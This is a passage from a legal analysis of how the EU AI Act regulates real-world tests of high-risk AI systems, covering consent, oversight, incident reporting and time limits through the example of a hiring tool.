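Because the register is closed to the public, outsiders can't easily establish whether any authority has approved a test. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, so the first silent approvals could have taken effect in early September without any announcement. Outsiders would learn of a test only if the provider, an official or a participant mentioned it. Confidentiality is reasonable for a firm's design secrets, but it's a poor reason to hide that a test exists. Publishing the provider's name, the system's purpose and the test dates would reveal little to competitors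 and would let researchers and applicants' groups ask questions while the test is still running.

The Omnibus also left the registration rules inconsistent for the newly admitted products. Amended Article 60 requires a lift maker, for example, to register its test, but Article 71 still defines the database as one for Annex III systems, and the title of Annex IX still refers to those systems. Since registration is a condition of lawful testing, a lift maker should ask the authority in writing how to comply.

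### The representative, the data and the employers

A provider established in the EU needs no legal representative. If the firm were in Boston instead of Amsterdam, it would have to appoint one established in the EU, so that the authority had someone there to deal with.

The Amsterdam firm does have to consider data transfers, because its engineers in India read the tool's log files. Article 60(4)(e) permits transfers outside the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires. For applicants' personal data, the firm could use the Commission's standard contractual clauses, a ready-made set of data-protection terms. The condition covers all data from the test. For non-personal data, such as error reports that contain no names, recital 141 points to the EU's Data Governance Act and Data Act.

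The firm must give each employer the instructions for use and all information relevant to the employer's decision to take part. It then signs an agreement with each employer that divides up their responsibilities. The agreement should settle who asks applicants for consent, which recruiters may overrule the tool and who deletes an applicant's data if the applicant withdraws. It must also cover other law, including data protection and equal treatment. Without an agreement, the firm and the supermarket's managers might each assume that the other was checking for discrimination.

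The firm's calendar looks like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | The firm gives the three employers the instructions for use and signs the agreements |
| 11 January 2027 | It submits the testing plan to the Dutch data protection authority |
| 10 February 2027 | The 30 days end. If the authority has not answered, the firm has approval only if Dutch law recognises silence |
| 15 February 2027 | It registers the test in the EU database |
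| 1 March 2027 | The first applicants consent and the test begins |
| 31 August 2027 | The six months end, unless the firm has already notified the authority of an extension and explained the need for it |
| September 2027 | It reports the final outcomes to the authority |

The firm can complete the first few steps in any order, as long as it finishes them all by 1 March. The plan leaves less than three weeks between the end of the 30 days and the start of the test, so a single request for further information could use up that time.

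### Cars, aircraft and machinery

A car maker must use Article 60a, which applies only in Member States that choose to allow live tests of Section B products. Those countries must adopt a framework, alone or with others, and notify the Commission before it takes effect. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act* also requires the authorities involved, including those that run roads and other infrastructure, to cooperate and remove practical obstacles. Machinery is in Section B too, so the maker of an AI-controlled factory robot must test in a country with a framework, while a lift maker can apply anywhere in the Union.

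The frameworks must contain most of Article 60, but not all of it:

| Carries over to Article 60a | Does not carry over |
|---|---|
| Testing at any time before release, alone or with deployers | Submission of the plan to the market surveillance authority, 60(4)(a) |
| Ethical review | Approval by the authority, including approval by silence, 60(4)(b) |
| EU establishment or legal representative; safeguards for data transfers | Registration in the EU database, 60(4)(c) |
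| Time limit; protection of vulnerable people; agreement with deployers | The requirement that people can reverse and disregard the system's output, 60(4)(k) |
| Consent and qualified oversight | |
| Withdrawal, inspection, incident reports, notice of outcomes and liability, 60(5) to (9) | |

Under Article 60a, the provider does not submit the plan for approval but must agree on it with the responsible authority, which might be the national vehicle regulator. Testing should therefore never begin just because the authority did not reply, which makes Article 60a stricter than Article 60 on this point.

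It is weaker on transparency, because the Commission receives each country's framework but no record of individual tests, so regulators in one country may not know what a manufacturer is testing in another. Recital 27 of the Omnibus gives no reason for dropping the reversal requirement. The likely reason is that some physical actions, such as an emergency stop on a motorway, cannot be undone. A framework must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and a country could rely on that duty to require a safety driver who can take over the controls.

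Article 60a(6) will cause more trouble because it can be read broadly or narrowly. Tests must comply with the law governing the product, but the requirements of that law must not affect Article 60a "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". The broad reading would allow a prototype on public roads even if a vehicle rule forbids it, while the narrow one would remove only procedural obstacles. A careful framework would name the vehicle rules it sets aside, so that manufacturers do not have to decide which ones still apply.

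## Consent: what subjects must be told and may refuse

Before the Amsterdam firm tests its tool on a job applicant, it needs that applicant's informed consent. The 2026 amendments left Article 61 unchanged, so the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* still applies. It requires "freely-given" consent, after the firm has explained in clear and concise terms:

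- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience that taking part may cause
- how the test will run, and how long the applicant will be in it
- the right to refuse, and to withdraw at any time without detriment and without giving a reason
- how to ask for someone to reverse or disregard the tool's ranking
- the test's EU-wide identification number, and whom to contact for more information

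The firm must date and document the consent and give the applicant a copy. Article 61 does not require a signature or time to think, so a tick box in the application portal followed by an emailed copy would probably be enough. The applicant can quote the test's identification number in a complaint to the authority but cannot use it to look up the test, because the register is closed to the public.

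Recruiters probably have to consent too, since the firm is also testing whether they still read low-ranked applications. Article 61 makes no exception for studies that work best when people do not know the aim. Recruiters who know the firm is watching for skipped applications will probably skip fewer, so the test may understate the problem.

### Withdrawal and deletion

If an applicant withdraws in the third week, a recruiter would have to consider the application without the ranking. The applicant may also request the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data under Article 60(5), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Under Recital 141, deletion follows withdrawal, while the article requires a request. The firm can avoid having to decide which applies by offering deletion on the withdrawal form. The supermarket can presumably keep its own copy of the application, which it needs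 to fill the vacancy.

Withdrawal does not affect "activities already carried out", so the firm can keep the statistics it has calculated. The rule is less clear if the firm has already adjusted its model using the applicant's data. The wording suggests that the firm need not retrain the model, but a data protection authority might disagree if the model could reproduce details from the CV.

Deletion can also hurt the applicant, because someone who suspects discrimination will need the tool's score as evidence. That person should ask for a copy of the score before asking the firm to erase it.

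### Age and disability

Article 60(4)(g) requires appropriate protection for subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but does not define "appropriate". The Amsterdam firm admits only adults. For applicants with disabilities, it could provide a consent form that works with screen readers and someone they can phone with questions. It could also check whether the tool marks down CVs that mention long sick leave.

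A test of exam-marking software would involve children. Articles 60 and 61 allow a legal representative to receive the copy of the consent record and withdraw on the subject's behalf. They do not set a minimum age for consent or require the child's own agreement, so national law governs these questions.

The condition does not cover people who are vulnerable because of poverty or unemployment. An applicant who is behind on the rent gets no special protection, though they may feel least able to refuse. Article 5 of the Act, which bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, covers those due to their social or economic situation, so the legislators had broader wording available.

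### Why the firm also needs a legal basis for the data

An applicant who consents to the test agrees to let an unfinished system play a part in their job application. That consent does not by itself entitle the firm to process the applicant's personal data, such as their CV. The firm also needs a legal basis under data protection law, and consent is only one of several. Recital 141, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, distinguishes consent to the test from consent to data processing.

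Consent is a weak basis for the firm, because data protection authorities doubt that people can freely refuse an employer. The firm might do better to rely on its *legitimate interests*, but it would then have to show that its need for the data outweighs the effect on applicants, and let them object. A public hospital would more likely rely on a task that the law gives it. It would also need a specific exception for health data, such as the patient's explicit consent.

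The firm may also need such an exception. Its weekly comparison uses sex, age and career gaps, which data protection law generally doesn't treat as specially sensitive. But the firm would need health data to find out whether the tool marks down people whose gaps come from illness. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, though only exceptionally and under strict safeguards. Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to deployers, which would include the three employers.

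Joining a sandbox does not remove the need for a legal basis for processing personal data. The EDPS's *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to state this in a recital, and recommended that the sandbox plan list the categories of personal data involved. The adopted recitals omit the statement, but the requirement still applies because Article 2(7) leaves data protection law intact apart from the special rules in Article 59. Without the statement, however, a small firm could easily mistake admission to a sandbox for permission to use the data.

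### The exception for law enforcement

Article 60(4)(i) allows law-enforcement tests without consent if asking for it would prevent the system from being tested, not merely make the test slow or expensive. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. The exception does not mention migration or asylum, so an authority that tests a program for assessing asylum claims must ask the asylum seekers for consent, and they may not feel free to refuse.

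It is doubtful whether a test without consent can ever have no negative effect. Suppose a police force tests a program that profiles suspected members of a burglary ring from their phone records. Asking them for consent would warn them. If detectives act on the results, anyone the program picks out, rightly or wrongly, may face surveillance or a search. The article makes no exception for negative effects that a person deserves.

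The police could instead run the program on live cases but seal its output until the investigations end, so that nobody bases a decision on it. Even this might fail under a strict reading of "negative effect", because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) that retaining people's data interferes with their privacy whether or not it inconveniences them. But if every interference counted as a negative effect, no test could use the exception. The term therefore probably means an adverse decision or worse treatment, and a sealed test can avoid both.

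Sealing the output has two drawbacks. First, the police learn how accurate the program is but not how detectives respond to it, and studying that response is a main reason to test in real conditions. Second, if the program detects a planned violent robbery, the police must either ignore the warning or break the condition that the output stay sealed.

Enforcement is also difficult because the subjects do not know about the test, and it is registered in the non-public part of the database. Once the police delete the data, an outsider can hardly check whether anyone was harmed. It would make sense for a data protection authority to examine the records before deletion, but Article 60 does not require this.

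### Whether a sandbox test needs consent

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 58*, on the agreed safeguards for live tests in a sandbox, does not mention consent. Neither do the recitals of the implementing regulation that Europalov reproduces, nor the articles of the European Commission's 2025 draft. On these provisions alone, an authority could accept another safeguard instead of consent, such as a second recruiter who reads every rejected application.

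Article 76(2) makes that reading hard to defend. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76*, authorities must verify that real-world tests in a sandbox comply with Article 60. They may waive only two of its conditions, the time limit and the protection of vulnerable people. Consent is a separate condition, so it still applies.

The better view is that a high-risk system needs its subjects' consent whether it is tested inside or outside a sandbox, because there would be no reason to let authorities waive parts of Article 60 in a sandbox if it did not apply there. A firm could object that the titles of Articles 60 and 61 refer to tests *outside* sandboxes, and that the definition of real-world testing refers to Article 57 *or* Article 60. For other systems, such as an ordinary customer-service chatbot, Article 60 does not apply, and consent probably depends on the safeguards that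 the authority negotiates.

There is also a practical reason to insist on consent. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) points out that individuals bear the consequences of a failed test in fields such as health care and employment. It is therefore odd that an authority may waive the protection of children and disabled people. The legislators may have assumed that the authority would agree on better safeguards of its own.

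### Comparison with medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has stricter rules for clinical investigations, the studies in which manufacturers try devices on patients.

| | Clinical investigation of a medical device | Test under Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | An ethics committee reviews every investigation and can block it | Only where other law requires it |
| Disclosure | Benefits, implications, risks and inconveniences, and alternative treatments | Nature and aims of the test, and possible inconvenience |
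| Procedure | An interview with a qualified member of the team, and adequate time to decide | Clear and concise information |
| Record | Signed by the subject and the interviewer | Dated and documented |
| Compensation | A scheme for injured subjects | Ordinary liability law |
| Data after withdrawal | The investigators may go on using what they have | The subject may have it deleted |

The AI Act gives subjects stronger rights only on deleting their data. Its lack of ethics review matters most, because a hiring tool's consent form might never be read by anyone independent. The market surveillance authority might read it, but in some countries a test is approved if the authority doesn't reply.

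The word "inconvenience" also poorly describes what can go wrong, since losing an interview because of a faulty ranking is a harm. A firm that followed the list in Article 61 literally might warn applicants about an extra form to fill in but not about the ranking. The Act's definition of informed consent prevents this, because subjects must know about all aspects of the test that are relevant to their decision. An applicant with a career gap would want to know that the tool may rank them lower because of it. The Amsterdam firm should tell applicants this plainly, and the Commission could remove the doubt by requiring a list of risks when it specifies the contents of the testing plan.

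### Four hard cases

A job applicant may consent because they expect a refusal to count against them. The best remedy is to keep the employer from learning who refused. In the firm's test, recruiters see no ranking for half of the participants. If the firm collects the consents itself and adds those who refuse to this group, recruiters cannot tell who refused. Applicants still have to believe this, so the consent form should explain it.

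Even if refusals are hidden, applicants still compete for the same vacancies, so someone who refused the test may lose an interview because the tool ranks a rival higher. The employer could reduce this risk by reserving a proportionate share of interview places for applicants without a ranking. If 60 per cent of applications have no ranking, 60 per cent of the places would go to those applicants.

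**Bystanders and people discussed in a chat.** Someone testing a health chatbot may describe a sister's depression. The sister has not participated in the test, so Article 61 probably does not require her consent. The same question arises for pedestrians near a test car, because Article 60a applies the consent rule to cars. The legislators wanted tests on public roads to be possible, and no manufacturer could run one if every passer-by counted as a subject, so passers-by are presumably not subjects.

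Consent was never a realistic protection for people affected by a test without taking part in it, so it is best to protect them by other means. A car maker testing a self-driving car can put up signs and employ a safety driver. A chatbot provider can strip names from stored conversations and delete them early. If a user tells the chatbot about their sister, data protection law also gives her rights over that information, but a gap remains because she can't easily use those rights if she doesn't know about the conversation.

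**Unknown risks.** Providers run tests partly to discover unknown effects, so they cannot list them all beforehand. Medical researchers have the same problem, so they tell patients what is uncertain and inform them again when something new emerges. The Amsterdam firm could write that it does not know whether its tool treats people with career gaps fairly and is running the test partly to find out. If the weekly comparison shows a problem in April, the firm should tell participants and ask whether they want to continue. Article 61 does not expressly require a second consent, though the definition of informed consent arguably does.

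This reply is convincing when the possible harm is limited. An applicant can sensibly accept an unknown flaw in a ranking if a recruiter can disregard the ranking and the employer can reopen the decision. The reply is much less convincing when a system could cause lasting injury before anyone notices, and in that case consent cannot make up for a poorly designed test.

The right to withdraw is effective only if taking part in a test leaves subjects able to use it. A companion chatbot may weaken their wish to leave if they become emotionally dependent on it. Most companion chatbots are not high-risk and fall outside Article 60, but one sold as a treatment for depression could be a medical device and fall within it.

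Withdrawal may also mean losing the companion, which a lonely user could experience as the kind of detriment that Article 60(5) forbids. The best response is to require users to act if they want to continue. Consent could expire every two weeks, and after a few days without the chatbot, a member of the research team could phone the user to ask about renewal. The provider could also let users who leave keep their conversations, and offer them support from a person. A dependent user might still renew every time, so the provider also needs someone with the power to end a user's participation for the sake of their welfare, even if the user wants to continue.

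### How volunteering skews the results

Consent protects subjects, but it also limits the firm's test to people who agree. Applicants with career gaps may be especially wary of an automated ranking, and they are the people the firm most needs to study. Companies that run A/B tests on users of released products largely avoid this problem, because Article 61 does not apply to them.

Suppose the firm approaches 4,000 applicants, 800 of whom have career gaps. If half of each group agreed, the test would include 2,000 people, 400 of them with gaps, and recruiters would see rankings for about 200 of those 400. If only a quarter of the people with gaps agreed but 1,800 of the others did, the test would still include 2,000 people, but recruiters would see rankings for only about 100 people with gaps. With rejection rates of 70 to 80 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between the two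 groups' rates would grow from about 6 to about 8 percentage points.

A larger sample would reduce that error but would not make the volunteers more typical. People who took a year of parental leave may agree readily, while people who spent the year in prison refuse. The tool might then appear to treat gaps fairly because the test included few of the gaps it treats worst. Randomisation makes the comparison between ranked and unranked volunteers fair, but it provides no information about the people who didn't take part.

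In medical research, volunteers can differ greatly from the general population. UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, invited about 9.2 million people, and 5.5 per cent took part. Fry and colleagues (2017) found that death rates at ages 70 to 74 were lower among these volunteers than in the general population, by 46 per cent for men and 56 per cent for women. The gap could be very different in a test of a hiring system, but an authority should be cautious about the results if few people consented.

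The firm can check for skew by asking the employers for anonymous totals on everyone who applied. If 20 per cent of all applicants have career gaps but only 10 per cent of the volunteers do, the firm can recruit more volunteers with gaps or give their results more weight. Weighting corrects the proportions, but it doesn't add data on kinds of career gap that are missing from the sample. Articles 60 and 61 do not require the firm to report how many people refused, so an authority that wants to judge the results should ask for that number when it approves the plan.

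## Oversight during a test

Once the test has started, the recruiters who use the ranking are the first people who can catch its mistakes. Under Article 60(4)(j), the Amsterdam firm, as provider, and the three employers, as deployers, must each oversee the test through people who are qualified in the relevant field and have the capacity, training and authority to do the work.

Capacity mostly means time. A recruiter with 100 ranked applications and a four-hour afternoon has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to spot a missing diploma but perhaps not to work out why a good CV is ranked near the bottom. Authority means that the recruiter can overrule the ranking without first persuading a manager who wants the tool to succeed. The training condition is stricter than the Act's general rule. Since the European Union's amending regulation took effect, the general rule has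 required companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of it. A provider that uses untrained overseers in a test breaches a condition of that test.

Recruiters see one application at a time, so somebody else has to watch the system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, illustrates this with a hiring system that transcribes applicants' speech and then scores it. The transcription makes more errors for some applicants, so their scores are unreliable. A recruiter can ignore the score and judge the applicant independently. A second overseer, who monitors the whole system, can switch the scoring off. A compliance team can also switch it off and propose a repair. In the Amsterdam test, whoever runs the weekly comparison of rejection rates would be the second overseer.

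The firm should also decide when recruiters may adjust a ranking. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for developers, including whether overseers can adjust a ranking outside the exceptional cases that the developer foresaw. Recruiters should be able to do so in a test, because the firm is looking for problems it has not foreseen.

### The authority's powers and staff

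The market surveillance authority can also demand information, check how the provider is running the test and inspect without warning, on site or remotely, according to Article 60(6) in Mishcon de Reya's text. Under Article 76, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can suspend or end the test in its own country, or order changes to any part of it, such as requiring a second recruiter to read every rejected application.

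The authority can act when it learns of a serious incident or has other grounds for thinking that the provider is not meeting the conditions on testing and consent. This is a lower threshold than in a sandbox, where the authority may suspend a project only if no effective mitigation is possible. Information about an incident can come from anyone, so a rejected applicant or a trade union could prompt the authority to intervene. The authority must give reasons for its decision, explain how the provider can challenge it and, where relevant, inform its counterparts in other countries that have hosted the test.

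Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can also obtain documents about a system from the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. A Dutch equality body could probably ask for the firm's testing plan, but it would first have to know that the test exists, and it has no access to the register.

These powers are only useful if the authorities have staff with time to use them. Published headcounts for the national authorities are hard to find. Article 70 requires Member States to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' staff and money, but not to publish the reports. The Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 64 that promises the AI Office "adequate resources". The promise gives no number, is subject to the normal budget procedure and does not cover national authorities. Because those authorities are behind schedule, providers will probably face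 few surprise inspections in 2027. If so, their own overseers will have to notice most problems.

### Ethics review and liability

A hiring test will usually need no ethics review, because Article 60(3) preserves only the reviews that other laws require. If a university took part, its own rules might require an ethics board to review the plan, which would give applicants at least one independent check.

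Article 60(9) makes the provider liable under existing EU and national law for damage it causes during the test. The provision does not create a new claim or a compensation fund, so an injured person has to base a claim on those existing laws.

Getting compensation can be difficult for a job applicant ranked by a system under test. If the ranking was discriminatory, the applicant could sue the employer, and EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the facts suggest discrimination. If the ranking was merely wrong, the applicant would generally have to show that they had a real chance of getting the job, which is hard for one candidate among hundreds. Someone injured by a test device has a stronger position because the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products released after 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require proof of fault. But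 the directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a missed interview. A manufacturer might also argue that a product under test has not been released. The AI Act would support that argument, but the defence could easily fail because the directive's own definition of release includes first use in the course of business.

### After a serious incident

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) sets out the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

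- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for a hiring tool because the tool ranks candidates, but a recruiter always makes the decision to reject them. Under draft guidance that the Commission published in September 2025, an output can still count if it contributes to harm through a human decision. Freshfields reports that one of the guidance's examples is a recruitment tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity.

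The draft also makes a breach of fundamental rights reportable only if it is serious and affects many people. That threshold suits a released product better than a test. A flaw that would exclude thousands of women after release might affect only 30 in a trial, and a provider could argue that 30 is not many. It would make more sense to count the people the flaw would affect in normal use, since the test is meant to find such flaws before release. The Commission could still add this. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank that postdates the Omnibus, still lists the guidance as a draft.

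The same page gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the reporting duty for Annex III systems. That may be right for released systems, because the rules that classify them as high-risk start only then. Relying on that date for a test is risky, because Article 60(7) contains its own duty to report incidents, which the Omnibus did not postpone.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

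| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement, which harms people in several Member States | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it can send an incomplete report first. It must report a death even if it only suspects a causal link. For medical devices, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already has a procedure for reporting injuries.

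Suppose that on Monday 10 May 2027 a recruiter at the supermarket chain notices that the tool has ranked all 30 CVs mentioning maternity leave in the bottom tenth. This is probably sex discrimination, so the supermarket and the firm treat it as a serious incident.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 May | The supermarket becomes aware of the pattern and stops using the ranking |
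| 1 | 11 May | It tells the firm, within the 24 hours that the draft guidance allows. The firm hides the ranking at all three employers, saves an unaltered copy of the model and its logs, and notifies the authority that it has suspended the test |
| 3 | 13 May | The firm reproduces the fault on the saved copy and immediately sends an initial report |
| 10 | 20 May | The authority's seven days to take appropriate measures end. It has also informed the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the Commission |
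| 15 | 25 May | The last day for the report, if the firm had needed longer to establish the cause |
| 21 | 31 May | Recruiters who never saw the ranking have reread the 30 applications. The firm either resumes the test with a corrected tool or ends it |

The firm hides the ranking on day 1 and does not correct it, because it has two duties that can conflict. Article 60(7) requires immediate mitigation. Article 73(6) forbids the provider to investigate by altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause before it has informed the authorities. Switching the tool off satisfies both, but retraining the model that evening could destroy the evidence.

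Deleting a withdrawn applicant's data could destroy evidence too, so the firm should first ask the authority what it must keep.

If mitigation fails, the provider must either terminate the test or suspend it until mitigation succeeds. If it terminates the test, it must also recall the system, using a procedure prepared in advance. Recall means removing the component from a lift or, for the hiring tool, cancelling the employers' access, removing installed copies and deleting rankings that recruiters have exported to their own spreadsheets, which is the easiest step to forget. Neither Article 60(7) nor Article 73 expressly requires anyone to tell the 30 women, but the firm should do so because they may want to withdraw or bring a claim.

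### Outputs that people can reverse

To limit damage before it becomes an incident, Article 60(4)(k) requires that people be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Article 14, the ordinary oversight rule for high-risk systems, lets an overseer disregard, override *or* reverse an output. For a test, the provider must ensure that people can both set an output aside before anyone acts on it and undo it afterwards.

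The hiring tool can meet this condition only until the supermarket fills the vacancy. Until then, a recruiter can reread a rejected application and invite the applicant to an interview. After that, correcting the ranking no longer helps the applicant. The employers could keep a few interview places open until each weekly comparison is complete, so that applicants whose rankings are corrected can still be interviewed.

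Other outputs are much harder to take back:

- **Advice that someone has followed.** A patient who skipped a dose because a program recommended it has already skipped it. A doctor can treat the consequences, but this is a remedy for the harm and not a reversal of the advice.
- **A belief that someone has formed.** A recruiter who has seen a score of 23 out of 100 may go on thinking of the applicant as weak after the firm deletes the score. A colleague who never saw it would have to take over.
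- **A message that an agent has sent.** If the hiring tool could also email applicants, a mistaken rejection would reach them within seconds. The firm could send a correction, but the applicant may have accepted another job.

The legal effect of this condition depends on the word "effectively". The sensible reading is that a person must be able to correct the output before it does lasting harm. A more lenient reading would require only that the provider can delete the output, whatever has followed from it. This would make the condition almost meaningless, because nearly any program can delete a record. A very strict reading would require every consequence to be reversible, which would rule out most tests that affect anyone.

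A provider can often arrange oversight by delaying the system's outputs until a person has reviewed them. A recruiting agent's emails can wait in an outbox until a recruiter approves them, and a doctor can see a medical program's advice before the patient does. But the provider then tests a slower and more closely supervised product than the one it means to sell. If the released agent will send its own emails, a test with an outbox will show what the agent writes but not the effects of sending those emails unchecked.

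### Why cars are different

Article 60a does not extend the reversal condition to cars, aircraft and machinery. The likely reason is that nobody can undo an emergency stop, but that explains only why the legislators dropped the requirement that decisions can be reversed. They could have kept the requirement that decisions can be disregarded, since a safety driver can often disregard a car's decision.

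The legislators also kept the whole condition for products in Section A of Annex I, where it causes the same difficulty. If software closes a lift door on a passenger's arm, reopening the door does not undo the injury. They may have wanted to leave the control of test vehicles to vehicle law, or they may not have considered products such as lifts.

A right to disregard the system would have guaranteed little safety on the road. In 2018 a self-driving test car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, which left the operator no time to use their authority to take over. Condition (j), which does apply under Article 60a, is therefore more useful, provided that national frameworks define "capacity" to include enough warning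 to act and working hours short enough for operators to stay alert.

### How well overseers catch errors

Oversight during a test depends on qualified people noticing when an output they review is wrong. The evidence casts doubt on whether they will, at least for bias.

The largest relevant experiment is by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first measured how hard 500 people worked at a task and how trustworthy they were in a game, then used the data to train two systems to advise on hiring and lending. One was optimised for accuracy and turned out to favour men and Germans. The other was designed to be fair on gender and nationality. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, with or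 without advice from one of the systems.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. An earlier conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues puts the rate at 55 per cent of cases, but the lack of difference between the two systems matters more, because a professional can agree with advice for independent reasons. In interviews, participants tended to put their employer's interests before fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the system. They were choosing among strangers in an experiment, not filling their own vacancies, so real recruiters might take more care, though they might also be in more of a hurry.

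*BiasLab* (2026) describes a separate study in which participants selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they worked without AI. When a racially biased system gave them recommendations, they chose the candidates it recommended up to 90 per cent of the time. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of decisions by humans, by AI and by the two together.

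Oversight is easier to measure in medicine, because a scan has a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
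|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved accuracy and incorrect advice pushed it below the level people reached unaided. Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group erred more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The advice was simulated and had an unusually high error rate, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital, though the direction of the effects probably does. The paper adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably help.

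Overseers can still be useful, but a test should measure their performance too. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, proposed this and argued that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests find that it fails to prevent harm. The Amsterdam firm could add fictional applications with deliberately bad rankings to the recruiters' queue and count how many of those rankings they correct. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans. The recruiters would know that some applications were fictional but not which ones, and missing one of the planted errors would not harm a real applicant.

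### What overseers can notice

Some errors are easy to see. If the tool ranks a pastry chef first for an accounting job, the recruiter will notice and disregard the ranking. The maternity-leave fault was also visible, because it affected every CV that showed maternity leave in the same way.

A smaller shift is harder to notice. Suppose the tool raises the rejection rate for applicants over 55 from 70 to 75 per cent. A recruiter who handles 40 of these applicants will reject about 30 instead of 28. Chance alone often moves that count by three in either direction, and each of the two extra rejections will look reasonable by itself, since most applicants have some weakness. More training would not help the recruiter much, because the evidence isn't in any single application.

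Someone has to compare how groups of applicants fare, as the firm does every week. Its random split is especially useful because if older applicants fare worse only where recruiters see the ranking, the ranking is probably influencing the recruiters, and they are not correcting it. Whether 2,000 applicants are enough to distinguish this effect from chance depends on its size. After release, the same comparison becomes part of monitoring.

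The comparison covers only the groups the firm records, so it would miss a bias against people with a particular accent or from a particular neighbourhood unless someone thought to look for it. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Three comparisons a week for 26 weeks make 78 in total. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about four of these would look significant by chance if each week's data were separate. After three false alarms, a firm may ignore a fourth alarm even if it is real.

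Medical researchers deal with this by setting rules, before a trial starts, for when to stop it. In larger trials, they also give the accumulating results to an independent data monitoring committee. Article 60 requires neither, but an authority could ask for both when it approves the plan. For the hiring test, a committee of one statistician and one employment lawyer, neither with a stake in the tool, would probably be enough.

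## Time limits and what a test can reveal within them

The Amsterdam firm must end its test on 31 August 2027, six months after it begins, even if the weekly comparisons haven't shown whether the tool is fair. Article 60(4)(f), in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows a test to last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The provider can extend the test by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why it needs the extra time.

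The first half of the rule can end a test early. If the employers have processed all 2,000 applications by June, the firm has what it needs and must stop then. But the firm writes its own objectives, so a vague one, such as "understand how recruiters use the tool", could justify a test of almost any length. An authority can prevent this by asking for a numerical objective before it approves the plan.

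The six-month limit applies to the test as a whole, so an applicant who joins in August takes part for a few weeks at most. It is unclear from Article 60 whether time under suspension counts toward the limit. If the firm loses three weeks in May to the maternity-leave fault, it should assume that those weeks count and use the extension to recover them.

### Extension by notice

The extension needs no new approval, so in a country where silence counts as approval, a test could run for a full year without any official having made a decision about it. The authority can still end or shorten a test that lasts longer than necessary, because such a test breaches a condition of Article 60, but it has to notice the problem first.

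That is acceptable where an official has read the original plan and knows what the firm is doing, but it is harder to justify after a silent approval. An authority that explicitly approves a test could ask the firm to send interim results with any notice of extension, and the Dutch draft law would let the authority make this a binding condition.

Extending a test may also require renewing participants' consent. In a test of a hiring system, each applicant takes part for a few weeks, so an extension mostly brings in new applicants, who give their own consent. In a test of a chatbot for depression, the same patients would continue. If the company told them to expect six months, it should ask for their consent again before the six months end.

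Article 60 does not expressly forbid a second test. The provider would need a new plan and a new approval. An authority should refuse if the system, employers and questions are all the same, because the time limit would otherwise mean very little. A redesigned tool or a new group of applicants is a better reason to test again.

### Longer tests in a sandbox

Article 57(5), as rewritten by the European Union's amending regulation, sets no maximum length for a sandbox project and refers only to "a limited time" under the agreed plan. The European Commission's 2025 draft would have made the length depend on the authority's capacity, how much of the conformity assessment the project covered, and the project's scale and complexity. The firm and the authority could have agreed to an extension no later than 30 days before the planned end. The adopted recitals that Europalov reproduces mention "time-limited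 participation" but give no figure.

The six-month limit applies by default to a live test inside a sandbox, but the authority may waive it under Article 76, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This waiver is the only clear way for the maker of a hiring tool or a medical device to test a system on people for more than a year before release.

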